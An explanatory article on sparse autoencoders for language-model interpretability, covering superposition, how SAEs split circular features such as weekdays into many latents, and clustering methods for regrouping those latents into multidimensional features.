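# Grouping sparse autoencoder latents after training to recover multidimensional features

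## Sparse autoencoders and features that need more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into pieces a person can interpret. Each piece is a single direction in the space of possible activity, but some of what a network represents needs more than one direction. For example, language models can place the seven days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An ordinary SAE splits such a circle into several separate pieces without indicating that they are related. Researchers apply grouping procedures to the trained SAE to try to identify which pieces belong together.

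### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which later layers use and modify. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old model still popular in this research because studying it takes little compute, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

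A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the vector carries: the text is in French, say, or the token names a month. The simplest hypothesis gives each feature its own direction w and makes the activation vector a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

If all the directions were at right angles, measuring one feature would not pick up any of the others. But a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 such directions, and language models appear to track many more features. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right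 angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and finally all five, in a pentagon.

Rarity matters because overlap does harm only when overlapping features occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each present with probability p, share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs if p is 0.01. Recovering the features requires a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values differently, because the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature,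 however rare the two become.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines this by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and some decoder must still be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It consists of two matrices, an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of its own columns. Leaving out constant offsets, training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity small over a large sample of activation vectors:

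||x − D·ReLU(Ex)||² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The penalty increases with activity in the code. In the classic version it is the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets its weight. Training normally fixes the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries for each input.

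Each entry of the code is called a latent. A latent fires when its entry is above zero, and it then adds to the reconstruction along its decoder vector, the corresponding column of D. Many authors used to call these units "features", but Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because research still has to establish whether a unit matches anything the network represents. A flat SAE has no groups of latents built into its architecture or loss.

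These dictionaries are large. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024 preprint, presented at ICLR 2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs for Mistral 7B with 65,536 latents each, sixteen for every dimension of the activation vector. Even much larger dictionaries seem incomplete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE that had resolved 13 million features in Claude. It had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there, and Olah guessed that the total number of features was at least a hundred times higher.

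To compare two decoder vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example:

- (3, 4) and (4, 3): (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- (3, 4) and (−4, 3): (3·(−4) + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0/25 = 0

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a value of 0.5 between two decoder vectors is strong evidence that they are related in some way.

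### Why the week does not fit on one direction

Suppose a network spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. The table gives each day's position in the plane and its coordinate along a single direction about 13 degrees away from Monday.

| Day | Position in the plane | Reading along the tilted direction |
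|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.00 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.43 |

Reading along Monday's own direction gives the first coordinate, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The tilted direction separates all seven days but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday, so moving one day ahead sometimes raises the reading and sometimes lowers it. Any single direction in the plane loses exactly half of the variance. A network could lay the days out along a line in calendar order, but Sunday and Monday would then be the two days farthest apart. Two coordinates avoid these problems because a step of one day is always the same rotation.

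A flat SAE has to describe this plane with latents that each represent one direction. It can do so accurately because several decoder vectors together span the plane, so the reconstruction error may not show any problem. The problem arises in interpretation, because people usually label each latent separately, based on the texts on which it fires most strongly. The labels might be "Tuesday", "Thursday" and "weekend". Each can be correct, but the list doesn't include the order of the days or the fact that they form a cycle.

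Bhalla, Fel and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They trained SAEs of five designs and mapped which latent responded most strongly at each point in the space that represents the weekdays. Individual latents specialised in particular days, and the boundaries between the regions where each responded most strongly depended on the SAE's design. The representation of months can be even more scattered. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of a Mistral 7B SAE for their response to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 percent of the activity within that set. Someone inspecting the dictionary would find these latents individually, among thousands of others.

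### When a feature is irreducible

Needing a plane cannot be the whole criterion, because any two unrelated features span a plane too. "Is in French" and "mentions a dog" together take up two dimensions, and nobody would gain by calling them one feature. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a multidimensional feature is more than a bundle of smaller ones. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector f of d numbers to each input on which the feature is active, and they look at how those vectors are distributed. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into Rf + c = (a, b), two lower-dimensional parts that meet at least one of these conditions:

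- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- **Mixture:** the distribution is a weighted sum of disjoint pieces, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. In the plain case the parts are never active together.

A feature that no rotation and shift can break up in either way is irreducible.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names. The two numbers often occur together, but if knowing one gives no information about the other, it is simpler to treat them as two features. Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older method for splitting data into parts that are independent in this sense. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed. A token that names a poodle has a value on the poodle axis and zero on the others, so the feature can be split into many one-dimensional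 features.

The circle fails the separability condition at any rotation. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The mixture condition is harder to rule out, because weekdays exclude one another just as breeds do, but the geometry differs. With twenty equally common breeds on twenty axes, 95 percent of the points are exactly zero on the poodle axis and so lie in a slice with one dimension fewer. The seven days share two dimensions, and no straight line passes through more than two of them, or 29 percent of the points. That is still above zero, so under a strict reading even an ideal seven-point circle is a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition into two scores that measure how reducible a feature is. They also point out that the definition is purely statistical. It describes how the points are spread,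 not whether the network computes with the plane as a unit.

Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text, from 10,000 possible words to 1,000 dimensions. Each month was by construction a single yes-or-no feature. The autoencoder's directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in the two dimensions where they varied most, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A circle of months in a real model might likewise be twelve correlated one-dimensional features under compression, rather than one multidimensional feature. Olah suggested using continuity to tell the two cases apart. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the named days also have meaning, and a single multidimensional feature is the more natural description.

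### What "linear" means here

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the word "linear" caused a dispute. In the 2024 Anthropic update, Olah conceded that his team's earlier definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circular feature can be linear in this sense without being one-dimensional. The published paper's title uses "One-Dimensionally Linear" instead of "Linear".

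So the weekday circle lies in a linear subspace, only not in a one-dimensional one. The curve itself has one dimension, since a single angle fixes the position on it, while the flat space that contains it has two. For grouping latents the second number is the relevant one, because decoder vectors span flat spaces. Dalili and Mahdavi write the resulting picture of an activation vector as

x = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + noise

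where the columns of each matrix Vᵢ span the subspace of feature i, the short vector zᵢ gives the position inside it, and only a few of the zᵢ differ from zero on any one input. If every Vᵢ has a single column, this is the earlier sum of directions again.

### The grouping task

One response to the mismatch is to build a new kind of SAE whose basic units are subspaces, as Dalili and Mahdavi do. The other is to keep existing SAEs, which are numerous and took a lot of computing power to train. Shi and colleagues report that one public collection, Gemma Scope, holds more than 400 SAEs and used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Bhalla and colleagues regard analysis after training as a workaround, but the best tool available until SAEs with a different basic unit exist.

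The task is to group the latents of a trained flat SAE, given a sample of the activation vectors it was trained to reconstruct, so that the decoder vectors in each group span the subspace of one irreducible feature and no group includes latents from another feature. The number of groups and their sizes are not known in advance. Latents of one feature need not have similar decoder vectors. In the ideal week above, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite, at −0.90. A procedure can use the directions of the decoder vectors, the record of which latents fire on which inputs, or both.

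## What a sparse autoencoder does with a circular feature

A grouping procedure works with whatever latents training has produced. It is easiest to see how training divides a circle among latents when the circle is the only thing to represent. Engels and colleagues tested this case by training SAEs with 2 and with 10 latents on points drawn uniformly from a circle of radius 1, using a sparsity weight λ of 0.1.

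In the SAE with 2 latents, both latents fired on every point. This was necessary because a latent can add its decoder vector but never subtract it, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their vectors. Training used the decoder's offset, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, to move the corner of the wedge away from zero so that the wedge enclosed the whole circle.

With 10 latents, the offset shrank to about zero. The decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some latents fired on any one point. Engels and colleagues point out that no choice of directions is canonical. Rotating all ten vectors by the same angle would leave the loss unchanged, so every rotation fits the data equally well. The vectors span the same plane in each case, and in a follow-up test clustering could still recover two such circles.

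In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) repeated the single-circle experiment at more sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each one fired on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

### Why many local latents cost less than two

Two latents and an offset can rebuild the circle exactly, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to use more. The sparsity penalty does. Take the point (0.6, 0.8) and suppose that the reconstruction is exact:

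- With 2 latents along the axes, the offset must be (−1, −1) for the wedge to enclose the circle. The latents have to make up for it, so they fire at 1.6 and 1.8, a sum of 3.4.
- With 4 latents, one in each direction along each axis, no offset is necessary. Two of them fire, at 0.6 and 0.8, a sum of 1.4.
- With 8 latents placed 45 degrees apart, the two nearest ones fire at 0.85 and 0.20, a sum of 1.05.

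Without an offset, the sum cannot fall below 1, because the point and the decoder vectors all have length 1. The table gives the average over the whole circle. Its last column is the relevant one for TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty.

| Evenly spaced latents | Average sum of the code, exact reconstruction | Share of squared length lost if only the nearest latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with offset | 2.00 | – |
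| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

More latents do better in both columns. Two spanning latents have to fire together almost everywhere, whereas with 24 local ones a single latent comes close to rebuilding any point. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes one latent per slice of a curved feature as the predicted optimum of an ordinary sparsity penalty, which applies separately to each coordinate that a feature uses. The paper also cites an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where SAE latents for curved lines each respond to a narrow range of orientations and together cover nearly the full 360 degrees.

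But the benefit of adding latents shrinks quickly. With λ at 0.1, going from 4 latents to 24 lowers the loss by less than 0.03, compared with a loss of 1 if the SAE leaves the circle out. Whether training achieves such small reductions depends on the data. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. The SAE had probably learned one latent for each direction along each axis.

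The form of the encoder probably explains this. An encoder gives each latent a direction and a threshold, and on a circle of fixed radius the threshold limits the latent to firing on an arc. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Four latents along the axes need no threshold, so they work equally well at every radius.

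Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic, since a feature can vary in strength. They looked for dense rings of latents in the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Twenty-four evenly spaced latents in a plane would each have a neighbour at a cosine similarity of 0.97. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour closer than that, but when the researchers checked one SAE, all of those neighbours had stopped firing. Very fine divisions of a plane therefore seem uncommon in language models, but this evidence doesn't rule out coarser ones.

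Real weekdays also differ from the toy circle in that their activations are clustered. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that weekday activations in Llama-3.1-8B form seven clusters around the ring, and that ordinary text does not fill the arcs between them. In the idealized case of seven points at radius 1, seven latents reconstruct every point exactly with a code that sums to 1, and an eighth would reduce neither the error nor the sum. A uniformly filled circle is therefore a poor guide to how many latents an autoencoder will learn for a feature with a few discrete values.

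### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues turned these possibilities into definitions that apply to any manifold, meaning the curved, low-dimensional set of points that a feature traces in activation space. An SAE captures a manifold if a small fixed set S of latents rebuilds every point x on it to within an error ε:

||x − Σ zᵢdᵢ|| ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in S

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The set may contain at most as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. The same latents fire for every point on the manifold, and their values give the input's position. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an idealized encoder would achieve this under certain conditions.

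In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, and the latents rarely fire together. Different latents become active in turn along the manifold, and a larger manifold needs more latents even if its dimension stays the same. In dilution, several redundant latents with overlapping ranges cover each part, and the total number of latents is often about ten times the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call both patterns "tiling".

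The toy SAE with 2 latents achieves capture only by using the decoder's offset for the circle. An SAE for a language model has one offset for all inputs, most of which have nothing to do with weekdays, so it can't set the offset to suit the weekday circle. Without such an offset, a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents to reach every direction in its plane, and a sparse code would fire only two of them at a time. Strict capture is more plausible if the circle lies away from zero, for instance because all seven days share a component that marks the token as a weekday. Three latents could then span the feature and all fire on every day.

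### A benchmark with known manifolds

To find out when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data with known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight types, for 48 instances in total: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred every instance, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make each data point, they chose a few manifolds at random, took one point from each, and added these points together with a little noise.

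They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, using nine sparsity budgets from 3 to 25. The sparsity budget is the number of latents allowed to fire on each input. They evaluated the SAEs on a million new sums of four manifolds each.

Their main score, restricted R², measures how much of a manifold a few latents can account for. For each manifold, the calculation runs as follows:

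1. Take the inputs in which the manifold is present, along with its true contribution m to each.
2. Pick the latent whose decoder vector explains the most variance in those contributions, remove the part it explains, and repeat until there are n latents.
3. Set all other latents to zero and decode, which gives a partial reconstruction m̂ for each input.
4. Compute R² = 1 − Σ||m − m̂||² / Σ||m − m̄||², where m̄ is the average contribution.

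A score near 1 when n equals the dimension of the manifold's subspace indicates that the latents capture the manifold. The score uses the latents' activations on the mixed inputs, so decoder vectors that span the right subspace are not enough for a high score if the wrong latents fire.

Restricted R² peaked at a budget of about 4. The number of latents that fired on at least a tenth of a manifold's points also changed with the budget, as did how widely each latent's points were spread over the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the results at the smallest budgets as shattering, at intermediate budgets as capture, and at the largest budgets as dilution, where many redundant latents fire on each point.

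The peak is weaker evidence for capture than this suggests. A budget of 4 for four manifolds allows one latent per manifold on average, but a circle needs at least two and a torus four. The same spanning set therefore cannot have fired on every input, so the peak is at the budget where a few latents accounted for the most variance. The evidence for a decline at lower budgets also comes from a single setting, a budget of 3. Superposition is also milder here than in a language model, because the subspaces of the 48 manifolds need about as many dimensions in total as the space has.

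Fel and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Bhalla's, ran a similar test with a stricter score. They matched each synthetic feature to the one unit whose firing best predicted the feature's presence. For a TopK SAE, that unit recovered about 53 percent of the variance, compared with 93 to 97 percent for SAEs whose units have several dimensions. The score allows only one unit per feature, so it doesn't measure how much a well-chosen group of latents could recover.

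### Trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then applied restricted R² to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used SAEs of the five designs from their weekday maps (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The test manifolds came from sets of short prompts that varied one quantity, such as the day, the year, a temperature or a person's age.

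Averaged over manifolds and designs, explained variance kept rising as latents were added and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifolds' dimension. A compact set of spanning latents would have produced an early plateau, so the SAEs had not captured these features.

Some of the extra latents may respond to something other than the intended quantity, because prompts can differ in other ways too. The researchers knew each manifold's true contribution in the synthetic data, but not in the language model. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day. For very similar prompts in the same model, Gupta and colleagues found that the largest direction of variation followed the clock time and was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. Latents that respond to the time could therefore count towards the weekday total.

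The firing patterns of individual latents are more direct evidence. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves, as neuroscientists call them, showing how strongly each SAE's ten most relevant latents fired as the year in a prompt changed. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the final digit and fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Each response rose and fell smoothly, and the ranges overlapped.

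This arrangement matters for grouping because some latents of the same feature can fire together while others never do. In an idealized version, 1987 activates one latent for the final digit 7 and another for the 1980s. Latents for two different final digits never fire on the same year, but each final-digit latent fires with every decade latent on one year of that decade. A procedure that looks only for latents that fire together, or only for latents that never do, would miss part of the group.

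*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 post from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives an example with simpler labels. On the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. The post places dilution between shattering and capture because neighbouring points share some of their latents but distant points may share none. This ordering is based on how much the sets of firing latents overlap. The synthetic benchmark orders the three by sparsity budget instead, which puts capture in the middle.

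Bhalla and colleagues conclude that trained SAEs are in dilution, based on the late plateau, the tuning curves and a mixture of attraction and exclusion between latents. The evidence against capture is fairly strong because it covers five designs. The evidence for dilution over shattering is less complete because it comes from one layer of one model, and the average curve does not show whether some manifolds are much closer to capture or shattering than others.

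They also compared different SAEs. Decoder vectors from separate SAEs matched only weakly, but the codes represented positions on a given manifold very consistently across SAEs. Similarly, in the toy circle, the plane is fixed even though the choice of individual directions is arbitrary. Two SAEs may therefore need groups of quite different latents to recover the same feature.

### Group size and dimension

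The number of latents in a group is therefore not the dimension of the feature. The toy circle occupied two dimensions whether 2 latents or 24 represented it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracks how many characters it has written since the last line break. Using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, they found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, with about two firing at a time.

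The count is a single number, so the manifold is a one-dimensional curve, but it bends enough that six dimensions are needed to hold 95 percent of the variance. The ten latents together reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder vectors.

The number of latents in a group limits the dimension of the feature they can represent, because n decoder vectors span at most n dimensions. But the span can overstate the feature's dimension, since decoder vectors in a trained SAE rarely lie exactly in one plane. Ten latents for a circle may span ten dimensions even though nearly all the variation in their joint reconstruction lies in two. The feature's dimension therefore has to come from the joint reconstruction, once the latents are grouped.

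## Grouping latents by the direction of their decoder vectors

The simplest procedures group latents using only the decoder matrix, and need activation vectors only after the groups are formed. They assume that the latents of one feature point in similar directions, or at least lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. In 2024, Engels and colleagues proposed finding multidimensional features this way, and their paper gives the main argument for it.

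### The argument for clustering by cosine similarity

Engels and colleagues start from a very plain algorithm. Link every pair of decoder vectors, weight each link by cosine similarity, delete all links below a threshold T, and treat each connected component as a group. A connected component is a set of latents that one can reach from each other by following links. The argument that such a group will match a two-dimensional irreducible feature runs as follows:

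1. Suppose that only two latents span the feature's plane. Both must then fire to reconstruct the feature, because otherwise the feature would be a mixture.
2. The sparsity penalty makes this expensive, so a large enough SAE spreads many latents over the plane instead.
3. Many vectors in one plane leave small angles between neighbours. The links between neighbours survive the threshold and join all the latents in a chain, even those on opposite sides of the circle.
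4. Different features lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so no links join their latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi have since put numbers on the second step. Suppose that a feature's subspace has d dimensions, that its points lie at distance t from zero, and that at most k latents may fire for it, with k smaller than d. The number N of decoder vectors necessary to rebuild every point to within an error ε is then at least

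N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a circle and one latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a sphere it is 2, and halving the error quadruples the bound. Once k reaches d, a basis of d vectors is enough. The theorem also assumes that the feature's points fill at least a small patch of directions. The seven weekday clusters described earlier don't, so the bound does not apply to them.

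The second result covers the case where a basis could already reconstruct the feature exactly. If two latents are at right angles, the sparsity penalty shrinks both activations, so the reconstruction falls slightly short along both axes. A third latent along the diagonal reduces both shortfalls at once. When this latent first becomes slightly active, it lowers the error term by 1.41 times as much as it raises the penalty, so adding it lowers the total loss. The proof applies to the classic penalty with the best possible code for each input, and not to TopK SAEs.

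The fourth step doesn't guarantee that different groups have nearly perpendicular subspaces. Engels and colleagues write that they will by construction, since every cosine similarity between latents in different groups is below T. But two latents with opposite decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of −1, which is below any threshold, even though they span the same line. The algorithm puts them in one group only if a chain of other latents links them.

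### A test with two perpendicular circles

Engels and colleagues checked the idea on synthetic data in ten dimensions. Each point was equally likely to lie on either of two unit circles, which occupied perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and every latent still in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. They then set a clustering algorithm to produce two groups, and the groups matched the planes exactly.

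To see what a group represents, they passed many points through the SAE, dropped those on which no latent in the group fired, set all latents outside the group to zero, and decoded the result. This almost exactly recovered the two circles. They used the same procedure on language models, where each group yields a cloud of reconstructed points to examine.

The test confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but the test was very easy. The circles never occurred together, they used only four of the ten dimensions, and each had far more latents than it needed. The researchers also supplied the correct number of groups.

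### Spectral clustering of a GPT-2 dictionary

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used a public SAE by Joseph Bloom with about 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7. They grouped the latents by spectral clustering, the same algorithm as in the toy test:

1. Compute the angular similarity of every pair of decoder vectors, a score based on the angle between them. The result is a matrix with about 600 million entries.
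2. Treat the matrix as a network of weighted links and compute the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from it. These give each latent a new, shorter list of coordinates, in which strongly linked latents end up close together.
3. Run k-means on the new coordinates. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

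Spectral clustering produced 1,000 groups with an average of about 25 latents each. It uses the whole pattern of links, so one stray link between two otherwise separate groups doesn't necessarily merge them. But the user has to choose the number of groups, and the method assigns every latent to one, including latents that aren't similar to any others. The researchers inspected about 500 of the groups by eye and found the circles of weekdays, months and years among them.

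### A nearest-neighbour graph for Mistral 7B

The similarity matrix for Mistral 7B's 65,536 latents would have about 4.3 billion entries, seven times as many, and Engels and colleagues found it difficult to run spectral clustering on all of them at once. They used a simpler graph method:

1. Link each latent to the two latents with the most similar decoder vectors.
2. Ignore the direction of the links, so that a link counts whichever of the two latents it started from.
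3. Delete links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
4. Return the connected components as groups.

The method doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it leaves latents without a surviving link ungrouped. On the layer 8 SAE, it returned roughly 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 latents, and weekday and month circles again appeared among them. Links this strong are very unlikely to arise by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

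In the ideal week from earlier, which has one latent per day, each day's two nearest neighbours are the days before and after it, at a cosine similarity of 0.62. The method keeps all seven links, which form a closed ring, so Monday and Thursday are in the same group despite a cosine similarity of −0.90.

The restriction to two neighbours can also split a ring into separate groups. If each day had three nearly identical latents, each latent's two nearest neighbours would be its own near-copies. No link would connect different days, so the method would return seven groups of three.

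### How many latents does the argument need?

Step 3 of the argument is that neighbours will be similar, but it doesn't specify how many latents this takes. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a rough answer. If m decoder vectors are spaced evenly around a circle centred on zero, neighbours are Δ = 360°/m apart and their cosine similarity is cos Δ. For five latents this is 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes every link and the feature is lost. With six latents the similarity is exactly at the threshold, and with seven it is above it.

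Real latents may also share a direction outside the plane, for instance one that marks the token as a weekday. Give every vector on the circle an extra component of size a along this direction. The vectors become (a, cos θ, sin θ), with length √(a² + 1), and the cosine similarity of two neighbours rises to

(a² + cos Δ) / (a² + 1)

Suppose a second circle, in a perpendicular plane, has the same extra component. This circle might represent the months, if both features share a direction for calendar terms. The dot product of two vectors from different circles is a², so their cosine similarity is a²/(a² + 1).

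| Pair of latents | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, 3 on the circle | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Neighbours, 4 on the circle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours, 5 on the circle | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Neighbours, 7 on the circle | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Neighbours, 12 on the circle | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Any two from different circles | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A shared component with a = 1 keeps a circle's five latents together, but it also raises the cosine similarity of every pair from different circles to 0.5, which is enough for the plain algorithm to merge them. At this threshold, the five latents form their own group only if a is between 0.62 and 1. With three latents per circle, no value of a works, because as a increases, the two circles merge before the latents within either circle are grouped together.

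The nearest-neighbour step in the Mistral method keeps the two circles separate when each has five or more latents, because each latent's two nearest neighbours are then on its own circle. This fails if the dictionary also has a latent that points along the shared direction. At a = 1, that latent's cosine similarity to every latent on both circles is 0.71, higher than the 0.65 between neighbours on a circle of five, so it would be the nearest neighbour of all ten latents and join them into one group.

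Latents of this general kind do exist. The forum post *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* compares SAEs of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2. The smallest, with 768 latents, had a single weekday latent that fired strongly on all seven days. The largest, with 98,304, had ten weekday latents, of which seven each fired on one day and three fired on all of them. A latent for all seven days would be of little use unless the days had a component in common. The three shared latents may carry most of that component, so it is unclear how much remains in the decoder vectors of the single-day latents. The smallest SAE also illustrates why Engels and colleagues require the SAE to be large enough, since its one weekday latent has no others to be grouped with.

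Groups in real dictionaries probably do not resemble the densely covered plane in the argument. Dalili and Mahdavi reclustered the same Mistral and GPT-2 dictionaries. They used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and a threshold of 0.5, without the nearest-neighbour step, for Mistral. For each group of more than three latents, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80 percent of the variance among its decoder vectors. The median group had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral.

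They take this as a sign that several latents share a low-dimensional structure. The Mistral figure only weakly supports that. Orthogonal vectors with no shared structure would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure leaves out a fifth of the variance and the average direction. The typical group is therefore far from being dozens of latents that lie near a plane, although a few groups could still fit that description.

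Bhalla and colleagues object more generally to using cosine similarity. A few latents that capture a feature's subspace may be nearly perpendicular to one another, and latents that cover separate parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three features in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperature) and compared all nine decoder vectors. The cosine similarities did not separate the latents by feature.

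This is a problem for deciding group membership by comparing pairs of latents directly. It is less of a problem for the graph methods, which can connect two dissimilar latents through others between them. In the ideal week, the latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday have negative cosine similarities with one another, so comparing only these three would suggest that they are unrelated. When all seven latents are present, the graph connects these three through the latents for the days between them.

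### Density-based clustering with HDBSCAN

A single threshold suits some groups better than others. Twelve latents evenly spaced around a circle would stay connected at a threshold of 0.8, while seven would need a lower one. HDBSCAN, a general-purpose clustering algorithm, doesn't need a fixed threshold. In effect, it forms connected groups at every threshold, keeps those that persist over a wide range, and labels the remaining points as noise.

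The forum post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, signed "Team Steer", uses HDBSCAN to cluster the decoder vectors of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a small Gemma model, with cosine similarity to measure distance. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90 percent of the latents as noise in every layer of the Gemma model. In the best GPT-2 layer, it placed about 35 percent of the latents in groups.

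The groups that remained often made sense:

- Seventeen latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 respond to compass directions: four to north, four to south, three to east, five to west and one to northeast.
- Five latents in layer 5 respond to different uses of the word "side".
- Eight latents in layer 5 respond to the days of the week and the word "Yesterday".
- Eleven latents in layer 8 respond to text about cooking, although some of their individual labels mention only punctuation or numbers.

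A group of latents can share a topic without representing one irreducible feature. The compass directions might form a circle, but the latents for "side" could represent separate one-dimensional features that have the word in common. These are also selected examples, and the post has no list of known features to check for ones HDBSCAN missed. The high share of noise is ambiguous for the same reason. HDBSCAN is right to leave out latents for one-dimensional features, which have no group to join, but it should have grouped latents spread thinly over a plane. These two cases can't be distinguished from the decoder vectors alone.

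Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering may make the results worse. The calendar post used UMAP to project about 49,000 decoder vectors into two dimensions before running HDBSCAN. This recovered a group of latents for individual years but none for weekdays or months, even though weekday latents selected by hand showed a clear arrangement. Little time went into refining the method, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the dictionary.

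*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a negative result for SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. The researchers reordered the decoder matrix so that related latents would show up as blocks, a method that had revealed two clusters in earlier work by others, but they found no meaningful blocks. The method arranges the whole dictionary along one line and could easily overlook a group of ten latents, so the result is evidence against large-scale clusters more than against small ones.

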